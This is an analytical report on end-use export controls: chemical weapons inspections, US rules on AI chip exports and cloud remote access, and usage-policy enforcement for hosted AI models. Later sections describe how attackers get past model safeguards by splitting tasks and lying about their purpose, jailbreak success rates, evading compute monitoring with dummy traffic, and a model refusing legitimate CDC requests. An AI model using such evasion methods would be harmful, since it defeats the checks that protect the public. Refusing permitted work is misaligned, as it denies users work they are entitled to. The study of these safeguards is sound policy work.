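The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. The lists serve mainly to determine what companies must declare and where the OPCW inspects.

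| Group | Example | Main rule for civilian plants |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Very small amounts; no more than one tonne in total per country |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and as an ingredient of mustard gas | For most, declare above 1 tonne a year; inspections possible above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Declare above 30 tonnes a year; inspections possible above 200 tonnes |
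| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Declare above 200 tonnes a year; inspections possible above the same amount |

Inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They normally give 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and five days for Schedule 3 plants and those making unscheduled chemicals. A plant's operators could hide some things in five days, but they would find it hard to rebuild the plant. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW made 241 industry inspections, when several thousand sites were open to inspection.

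A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory if it suspects a violation. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal intelligence and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, and the last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. That April, while the removal was under way, people in northern Syria reported helicopters dropping containers of chlorine on their villages. OPCW investigators concluded that someone had used chlorine there repeatedly. In 2016 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations blamed government forces for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, which the government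 denied.

Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, and because it isn't an organic chemical, plants don't have to declare that they make it. Adding it to a list would have achieved little, because industry makes tens of millions of tonnes a year and Syria needed some for its water supply. A few cylinders are enough to attack a village. Nobody taking stock could have noticed that so few were missing, and nobody could have spotted a false statement of their intended use when Syria bought them.

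The general purpose criterion still mattered because it made the chlorine cylinders illegal weapons, so investigators could treat the attacks as violations. They could look for victims, witnesses and remains of the cylinders, evidence that misuse of a computer seldom leaves. But this evidence appeared only after people had been hurt, and members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, seven years after the first reported chlorine attacks.

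### Which of these advantages could computing share?

Nuclear inspectors can weigh a scarce material. Computer chips can be counted, but even a complete count does not show what they are calculating. Software is harder still to track, because copying it leaves the original in place and an inventory would show nothing missing. The quantity test used for chemicals might help a little. A small company with far more computing power than its business needs would look suspicious, like the Chinese buyer whose machine tools exceeded what its airliners required. But many AI companies could plausibly use almost any amount of computing power.

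Both treaties also benefit from having a limited number of large sites to inspect. Like enrichment plants, the biggest data centres are expensive, use a lot of electricity and are hard to conceal, so inspectors could visit them regularly. They could not visit every office with a rack of servers, much as they could not visit every site that uses chlorine.

A treaty could give inspectors the right to enter computing facilities, but it would be hard to decide what they may see. At a chemical plant, the OPCW can set its analysis equipment to report only whether a sample contains chemicals relevant to the convention, so the company keeps its other secrets. A similar test for programs would have to recognise a forbidden calculation without revealing legitimate ones, which is much harder for the same reason that supercomputer logs revealed so little about how the machines were used.

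A ban that binds users would be the easiest to extend to general-purpose technologies. An export licence mainly binds the seller, but the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to criminalise the acts it prohibits, for everyone on the state's territory and for its citizens abroad. The convention's ban on developing chemical weapons already covers a person who designs one on a computer, regardless of who sold the computer or what the buyer declared.

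## Can rented computing power be limited by use?

A company can train an AI model on chips rented from a cloud provider, a business that runs data centres and sells access to the computers over a network. A researcher in Beijing could use chips in Malaysia this way, and no hardware would cross a border when the work starts. US officials call this remote access.

Renting gives a supplier more control after the deal than selling does. The maker of a pump has little influence over it once it has left the factory, but a cloud provider keeps the machine, sees some of what its customers do, and can close an account in minutes. A customer who breaks the rules also has to keep logging in and paying, which gives the provider repeated chances to notice.

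A cloud provider may not want to find out that a customer is misusing its chips. A chip maker may sell to a server company, which sells to the owner of a data centre, who leases the computers to a cloud company, which rents them to customers. The American exporter has to answer to BIS but knows little about those customers. The cloud company knows the most about them but relies on them for revenue. If it rents 760 chips to one customer all year at $2 an hour each, it earns about $13 million, which gives it a good reason not to ask how the chips are being used.

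### What a cloud provider can see

A provider learns a fair amount about its customers through routine operations. It needs their names and chip hours to bill them, and it monitors power and network traffic to keep the equipment running.

| What the provider sees | What this can suggest | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Who the customer is | Who is behind the customer |
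| Number of chips and hours | The scale of the work | What the work is |
| Traffic between chips | Many chips working on one calculation | Whether it is a language model or a climate simulation |
| Traffic with the outside world | Whether the public is using the service | What people use it for |
| Electricity use | Whether the chips are busy, and in what rhythm | What they are calculating |

A know-your-customer check, in which a provider finds out who a customer is and who owns it, covers only the top row. Banks have long made such checks. They are fairly cheap and don't require the provider to look at customers' work.

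To find out more, the provider would have to read the customer's programs and data. It often could, because it owns the machines that handle them, but businesses rent computers on the understanding that the owner will not read their files. Some AI chips can also keep data encrypted while processing it, so even the data centre's operator can't read it. The daily logs of exported supercomputers had much the same limit.

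### Training, or something else?

American officials worry most about Chinese companies training advanced models, and in principle providers can often recognise training without reading any data. To train a large language model, thousands of chips each process a share of the text, combine their results, adjust the model and repeat the process for weeks. The provider sees heavy traffic between the chips, power use that rises and falls in step across the whole group, and occasional bursts of writing to storage when the customer saves a copy of the model.

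A company that runs a finished model for the public leaves a different pattern. Requests arrive from outside, small groups of chips process them separately, and demand usually drops at night.

The patterns overlap, however. A weather simulation, like model training, ties many chips together for a long calculation. A company that uses one model to write millions of practice examples for another keeps its chips busy day and night without serving the public. Developers also train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which mixes running a model with adjusting it. A customer who wants to hide training can add pauses, send meaningless traffic or spread the work over several accounts. These tricks slow the training, but the customer may accept the delay if it would otherwise be unable to train at all.

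Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, of whom 20 are training advanced models. If the detector catches 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it raises 67 alarms, of which 18 are correct. The provider's staff could reasonably telephone 67 customers. But if the provider runs the same detector on 100,000 small accounts, 20 of which are training advanced models, it gets about 5,000 false alarms and 18 correct ones. These error rates are illustrative, but better ones would not remove the difference between the two cases. Detection is most practical among the few largest customers, and an alarm is better used as a reason to ask questions than as proof.

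Even a detector that identified model training without error would not show whether a customer was breaking an end-use restriction. Training a model is not in itself a military use, and from the outside, a model being trained to plan bus routes could look identical to one being trained to plan air raids.

### The terms for selling chips to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for four years it left renting them largely unrestricted because of an old legal opinion. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese laboratory that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully rent the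 same chip in another country.

In January 2026, BIS loosened its rules on sales of advanced chips to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse to license. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP whose memory was also below a certain speed. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and it qualifies for case-by-case review.

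To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify that the sale meets a list of conditions, some of which are much easier to check than others.

| Condition | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| China and Macau receive no more than half as many units of the chip as customers in the United States | BIS, from the exporter's sales figures |
| The chip performs as the exporter describes | An independent laboratory in the United States, which tests a sample from each shipment |
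| US customers do not have to wait longer for their orders | BIS, roughly, from order books |
| The use and the user are not military | Nobody directly |
| The buyer screens its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users | Mainly the buyer |
| The exporter lists remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and five other places | Officials, who can compare the names with their own records |

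The laboratory test guards against the kind of lie Toshiba Machine told about its milling machines. The volume cap is also easy to apply because it only requires counting. If Nvidia sold 100,000 H200s in the United States, it could send up to 50,000 to China.

The ban on military use depends on the exporter's word about an overseas customer. The screening of remote users depends on a Chinese data centre turning away Chinese customers whom the US government distrusts, such as companies on the Entity List. Some data centres may do this to protect their supply of chips, but US officials would need the Chinese government's cooperation to confirm it, and American inspectors have often struggled to get that cooperation. The restriction therefore comes mostly from the conditions on quantities and specifications, while the conditions on use are closer to the end-use statements that the Bucy panel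 distrusted.

The January rule also treated Chinese companies differently according to where they put the chips. A company in Shanghai could get case-by-case review for H200s, but BIS still applied a presumption of denial if the company's subsidiary in Singapore wanted the same chips.

### Twelve million units of TPP

Even the restriction on selling to Chinese companies abroad had become uncertain. BIS had required a licence for such sales since November 2023. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration moved the requirement into a much broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later the Trump administration announced it would not enforce that rule, and exporters asked whether they still needed licences to supply Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia.

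BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips covers entities headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the preceding year. BIS told legitimate data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had.

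BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies. The rule restricts companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Officials will review applications case by case.

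A volume of computing power is significant above 12 million TPP. That is roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 TPP each, or 334 of a newer chip with 36,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit also applies across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network as a single whole.

A customer with 760 H200s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. Developers of the leading models use far more chips. The limit therefore lets Chinese companies run models, adapt existing ones and train smaller ones, but not train a leading model quickly in a single data centre.

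A supplier that sold chips to a data centre in good faith has not broken the rule if the centre later takes on a large Chinese customer. But the centre's owner or operator then needs its own licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. This improves on the usual export licence, which mainly binds the seller, because the duty falls on the company that can see who is logging in. Operators that already served such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

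The rule's other main part now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies in those countries are exempt if they file monthly reports. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

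### An end-use control that ignores the use

BIS calls the limit on data centres an end-use control, but in the terms used here it is mostly an end-user restriction with a cap on quantity. Whether an operator needs a licence depends on where its customers are headquartered and how much computing power they get, not on what they use it for. A Shanghai drug company that rents 800 H200s in Malaysia to look for new antibiotics exceeds the limit, but a Chinese missile designer that rents 700 does not.

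This amounts to conceding that the use of rented computers is too hard to police, even though renting gives the supplier far more information than selling does. BIS's reasoning resembles the Bucy panel's argument for judging products by their intrinsic utility. Computing power on this scale "can be used for training or running" advanced models, which could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and other activities that threaten the United States. Officials therefore control the capability regardless of the customer's stated purpose.

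The concession matters less if the aim is broader than preventing military use. BIS wants to "undermine the ability" of companies from these countries to train advanced models with American chips. For that purpose, it makes sense to ask where a customer is headquartered, and the customer's peaceful intentions are irrelevant. But the restriction then hurts the Shanghai drug company as part of a policy against Chinese AI in general. The fungibility objection from the 1970s leads to similarly broad restrictions, since almost anything that strengthens a country's economy can help its army.

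One part of the rule does depend on what the customer computes. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos an online service shows its users, because it does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. This end-use exemption raises the old problem of detecting false declarations, because a social media company may well run a recommender and develop a chatbot on the same kind of chips.

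An operator could look for the heavy outside traffic that a recommender serving millions of people should produce. But the company also has to train its recommender, and to the operator that may look much like training anything else. A company that does run a popular video service would have the most believable cover story, much as a real chemical company does when it orders pumps.

### Front companies and the Megaspeed case

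A customer's headquarters are easier to check than its purposes, but it can lie about both. A Chinese laboratory could ask a friendly company in a third country to rent the chips and pass on the passwords, or set up a new company with a local director and no visible Chinese owner. The November rule makes such arrangements illegal. It covers computing supplied "directly or indirectly" and requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Suppliers may still fail to detect these arrangements, and one that has asked reasonable questions and received convincing answers is unlikely to be held liable under the knowledge standard.

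A customer could also rent 700 H200s from each of three unconnected operators, staying below the limit at each one without lying. It could not easily train one large model that way, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. But it could run finished models, generate training data or carry out many small experiments, because that work can easily be split among separate groups of chips.

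In September 2025, BIS tried to address another kind of hidden ownership by extending the Entity List to subsidiaries. Under this rule, a company is automatically subject to the same restrictions if listed companies together own at least half of it. For example, if two listed companies each own 30 percent of a third, exporters have to treat the third as listed. Before the rule, a listed company could keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary until officials found the subsidiary and listed it.

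The rule lasted six weeks before BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026 while the agency continued to study the matter. The rule would return automatically on 10 November unless BIS extended the suspension. Whether the rule returned matters little to a data centre with a large Chinese customer, because the November rule on remote access already covers every company with a Chinese parent, listed or not. But it affects whether exporters of less advanced goods can still sell them to a listed company's subsidiary.

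The most prominent suspected case of evasion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, using Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, who used to lead Megaspeed, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* appeared alongside a figure of more than $7 billion for Nvidia chip sales to China linked to her. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how many chips entered China illegally.

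US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips did. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives the government's account. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce Department agents and Singapore police checked its premises and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

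Moving chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout, but the export rules, under the opinions of 2009 and 2014, did not cover leaving the chips in Malaysia and renting them to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's lawyers note that BIS has now made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rental arrangements were legal, so operators may still end up in court over them.

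The case also shows how long a buyer under suspicion can avoid a public penalty. Nvidia, which could stop selling, acted within weeks of the request for its records. The government took longer. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay was not due to a lack of evidence.

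### Chips that report their location

Some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips after export. One way to do this is to give each chip a secret key that is hard to copy. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the trusted computer measures the delay. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

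A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets an answer one millisecond later, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. The chip could be in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia. It could not be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

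The method can show that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a poor connection can also slow the response. An unplugged or broken chip gives no response. Officials would therefore have to treat a missing response as a reason to visit, which would at least give BIS's few inspectors a better list of places to go. The relocation locks on some machine tools are stricter because they also stop the machine from working.

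Tracking would help with smuggling, and Nvidia or an investigator might have used it to test the suspicion that Megaspeed's servers had left Malaysia. It would not help with remote access, because a chip's location in Malaysia does not reveal whether its user is in Beijing. Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports to a company under American law, and hackers could attack the reporting system. In 1997, critics of VeriSign's certificates objected to giving the US government a hidden off switch in other people's businesses. Measuring distance does not require such a switch, but buyers would have to trust the manufacturer that there isn't one.

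### Costs, privacy and enforcement

Most of the burden of the November rule falls on operators outside the United States. Before BIS issued it, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that limits on remote use could mean more compliance work for cloud and data centre companies in Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, so that BIS does not count them together. Separating them reduces flexibility and leaves some chips idle. American-owned companies in the five diversion-risk countries are exempt from the new licence requirement for shipments, giving them an advantage over local rivals. BIS can enforce its rules against an American parent more easily than a Malaysian one, so the difference is not arbitrary, but local companies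 have reason to resent it.

A rule based on where a customer is headquartered protects privacy better than a real end-use restriction would. The operator has to ask who owns the customer, as banks already do, but can leave the customer's files alone. To enforce a ban on military calculations, somebody would have to look at the calculations, and honest companies would have to expose trade secrets to show that they were complying. The January terms are more intrusive because exporters must give the US government a list of remote users, including Chinese companies that rent computers in China.

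Supporters of the rule can argue that it is easier to enforce than most export controls. A customer renting thousands of chips needs an operator large enough to own them, and such operators need a steady supply of new chips. BIS can cut off that supply without catching a violation as it happens. American rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it abolished the AI Diffusion Rule. In the 1990s, a buyer could get strong encryption from a German company instead, but a European data centre with Nvidia chips is under the same rule as a Malaysian one.

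The limit itself is harder to police from outside. With their servers and cooling, 760 H200s use roughly one megawatt, a small share of the power a large commercial data centre uses. An inspector could count the chips in the building but would need the operator's customer records to learn who was using them. BIS has only a handful of officers stationed abroad, and the rule gives them many more companies to watch. The agency announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS can still enforce a rule it did not write, but the arrangement suggests that senior officials in Washington had lost patience with the agency.

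### Are Chinese laboratories slower as a result?

It is too early to measure the effect of the November rule, because operators with existing Chinese customers have until February to apply for licences, and BIS may grant some. The rule will probably slow some laboratories in the short run, because those that planned their training around rented chips cannot replace them in a few weeks.

But a Chinese laboratory can still rent below the limit, apply for a licence, use Chinese chips, or buy H200s under the January terms if officials approve the sale. If Nvidia sent 50,000 H200s to China in a year, that would be about 66 times the amount at which a foreign data centre needs a licence. The two policies can be reconciled, since the January terms cap the total and exclude the fastest chips, while renting abroad had no cap and included them. Even so, every approved sale to China makes the limit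 on renting less effective.

One could also argue that the United States should prefer Chinese companies to rent American computing power rather than use Chinese chips. An American-controlled provider that rents to a Chinese laboratory knows how much computing it uses, earns money from it, and can cut it off in a crisis. The United States loses these advantages if the laboratory moves to Chinese chips at home, much as it lost the chance to supervise India's second Cray. The strength of this argument depends on how good the Chinese chips are. While they remain slower and scarcer, having to use them delays a laboratory, and Washington may value that delay more than what the provider can learn about its customer. Once they catch up, the main effect of refusing to rent will be that American companies lose customers.

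## Can a developer enforce rules on how its hosted model is used?

A hosted model is an AI model that users reach over a network and that runs on computers controlled by its developer or a partner. A cloud provider renting out bare chips mostly sees who its customers are and how heavily they use the chips. The developer of a hosted model can usually also read what customers typed and what the model answered. No earlier supplier or inspector could see so much of how a product was used. Hosted models therefore offer about the best conditions possible for enforcing end-use restrictions on a general-purpose product.

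### What developers forbid

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a *Usage Policy* that lists what customers may and may not do with its AI. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. It is an end-use restriction in the strict sense, because Anthropic excludes no industry as such and judges customers by what they do with the models. Ordinary users may not use them to design weapons, break into computers without the owner's permission, track people without their consent or recommend whom the police should arrest. The policy also forbids erotic chat.

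Anthropic allows other uses with conditions. If a company uses Claude to recommend a medical treatment, turn down a loan or rank job applicants, a qualified person has to review the recommendation first, and the company has to tell the patient or applicant that AI was involved. If Claude controls machinery that could injure someone, a person must be able to stop the machine, and its safety limits must work without the model. One exception is that, where the law permits, an insurer may pay a claim without human review, but it still needs that review to refuse one.

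OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also forbids weapons development and malicious hacking in its *Usage policies* (2026), and it adds bans on real-money gambling, academic dishonesty and political campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as large-scale messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions for particular customers. OpenAI can exempt a partner from some rules, but only for the approved use and under the agreed conditions. Police forces, intelligence agencies and armies need OpenAI's approval before they use its models for their work. Anthropic can write separate terms for government customers, and it lets security researchers and life scientists apply for looser filters.

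Until November 2022, OpenAI used a system closer to export licensing, in which developers had to register the applications they built on its models. It then dropped registration and relied on automated and manual monitoring. US officials had made a similar change in 1996, when they stopped licensing most supercomputer sales, but unlike OpenAI, which could watch every request, they had no way to monitor what buyers did next.

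### From sign-up to ban

Enforcement happens in several steps, and each step sees something different.

| Step | What it sees or does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | Names, payment details, network addresses and sometimes documents | Who is behind a believable customer |
| Training the model to refuse | The conversation in progress | Other conversations, and whether the user is lying |
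| Classifiers | Signs of forbidden content in each request and answer | The purpose of an ordinary-looking request |
| Human review | The history of a suspicious account and its links to others | Accounts that nothing has flagged |
| Warning, limit or ban | Stops or slows the account | The same person under another name |
| Report to the authorities | Lets police identify and search a suspect | Suspects in countries that will not cooperate |

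Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. They can also run a classifier, a separate program that scores what goes into the model and what comes out, and is usually smaller and cheaper to run. The classifier can stop an answer partway through or refer the account to a human investigator. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow the account down or close it. OpenAI lets users appeal.

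Both companies promise to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Neither policy contains a similar promise about weapons or hacking, so each company largely decides for itself whether to report those to the police.

A developer can't monitor all its customers equally well, because some businesses negotiate terms under which it deletes their requests soon after answering them. This protects trade secrets, but it leaves investigators with little to read if they suspect misuse a month later.

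### Two kinds of error

A classifier can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one. In early 2025 Anthropic researchers reported both error rates for classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Of 10,000 artificial prompts written to get around a Claude model's training, 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by about 24 percent. In a public challenge that February, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels of a demonstration version.

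These results are impressive, but false alarms are an even bigger problem here than for a cloud provider trying to detect model training. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them come from people trying to make such weapons. At the published rates, the classifiers would stop about 96 of the 100 and also block about 38,000 extra harmless conversations. Only about one in 400 of these blocked conversations would come from someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic accordingly tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

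The 4.4 percent is also a rate per attempt. If every attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tried 50 times would have an 89 percent chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that stops one version of a question will probably stop a similar one. Still, account bans matter as much as filters because they limit the number of attempts. No developer's safeguards stop every determined user. Models and filters have changed a lot since 2025, so today's error rates may be quite different.

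A model can also make the opposite error and refuse a legitimate customer. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic worked with its partners to adjust the model to the agency's mission. A model that judges a request by its wording may not know who is asking, or may have no reason to believe what it is told about them.

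### What the companies have caught

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published reports on misuse that they detected. In its best-known case, from September 2025, Anthropic concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers lied about their purpose and split the operation into small technical tasks, most of which looked innocent on their own. Anthropic eventually detected them because the activity went on for so long. Over about ten days, it mapped the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and told the victims and the authorities.

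The attackers lied about how they would use the model and then used it for break-ins. Anthropic discovered this within weeks, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. By contrast, the buyers of the Leningrad milling machines had them for about two years before anyone outside found out.

Google's security analysts reported in November 2025 that the company's Gemini model had refused to help a user with a hacking task, then answered when the user returned with an innocent explanation. Judging such an explanation from the text alone is about as hard as judging an end-use statement for a pump.

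OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024, or about two a month. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users. The count alone is not enough to tell whether organised abuse was rare, OpenAI found only the clumsiest groups, or it published only the most interesting cases. The export inspectors' ratings had the same weakness, since nobody knew how many dishonest buyers had passed. Someone who splits a project among three developers' models is even harder to find, because each company sees only a third of the work.

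Developers could estimate how much abuse they miss by testing themselves. Suppose a company secretly hired people to open 100 accounts and attempt forbidden work, and its investigators caught 60 of them. If the same investigators caught 300 real abusers that year, the estimated total would be about 500. Real abusers may be more careful than hired ones, so this would probably be an underestimate. Outsiders would still learn more from it than from a list of successes.

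### Stronger tools for vetted users

Some requests look the same whether the person asking is defending a system or attacking it. A hospital's security team looking for a flaw in its software, for example, might ask the model the same question as criminals looking for that flaw. A filter that sees only the request must allow both or block both, so the developer needs to know something about the users to treat them differently.

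Developers have therefore begun to vet users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program adjust filters for approved applicants. OpenAI started a similar scheme for security work in February 2026. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model further. It announced the model in April 2026 and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work instead of putting it on general sale. According to the California court, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several US agencies before making the model available outside the company, and later gave government partners access.

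Vetting users resembles the exemption that let banks buy strong encryption in the 1990s, since both rely on who the users are to limit how a technology is used. But a security consultant may not have regulators or a duty to keep records, as a bank does, and an approved employee can still misuse the tool or lose a password. Unlike the encryption exporters, the developer can keep monitoring approved users and withdraw their access. Neither company's usage policy gives figures for how many applicants it approves or how often approved users break the rules, so it is hard to tell whether vetting keeps out anyone except people who would never have applied.

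### Accounts from barred regions

Developers also restrict who may use their models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and several other places, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are controlled by owners from those places. A few weeks later BIS adopted a similar ownership rule for the Entity List.

A company in a barred region can reach a model through accounts opened under false details or through an intermediary that resells access. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using such access to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers commonly and legitimately distill their own models to make smaller versions, but Anthropic forbids others to distill its models without permission, and OpenAI forbids customers to use its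 models to train substitutes.

According to Anthropic, the three laboratories exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 messages per account, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks, so few of the accounts would have looked odd on their own. Anthropic linked them by comparing network addresses, payment details and the timing and wording of requests, and in some cases by using information from other companies. Anthropic was still watching MiniMax when it released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to the new version.

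These claims come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. If they are right, the investigators did well to connect the accounts, but the laboratories already had their 16 million exchanges by then, and closing an account does not remove what a rival model has learned from it.

Both developers have since made these rules more explicit. OpenAI's November 2026 policy forbids customers to use its models even to choose or grade training material for a competing model. It also requires services that give others direct access to its models to get OpenAI's approval first. This makes the intermediary responsible for knowing its customers, much as BIS does with data centre operators, but an intermediary that hides its business from OpenAI is unlikely to apply.

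### The customer that refused the limits

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was the hardest customer to restrict. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic allowed the department some uses that it denied the public, including analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. It kept two bans throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

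Anthropic could not enforce these bans. The California court found that they were purely contractual and that the company had no direct view of how the department used the model. A monitor in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Once a partner had installed a model, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The arrangement was more like selling a pump to a chemical company that has signed an end-use statement than like providing an ordinary hosted service.

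In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the military. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

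The department's officials held that Congress, the courts and military commanders set the limits on lawful military action, and that a supplier should not add its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines, which he regarded as an approval role in military operations. The department also argued that it could not trust a hostile supplier to maintain the integrity of a model whose workings nobody fully understands. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the department, argued more narrowly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations.

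Anthropic replied that its objections were technical as well as moral. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. He said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

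Anthropic filed two cases because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation while the case continued |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the designation under one law, the ban on federal use and the ban on contractors |
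| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case; no decision by mid-November |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, though she accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. She noted that the government had backed away from its original claim that Anthropic had a back door into installed models. The department was still negotiating the day after it signed the designation, when Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

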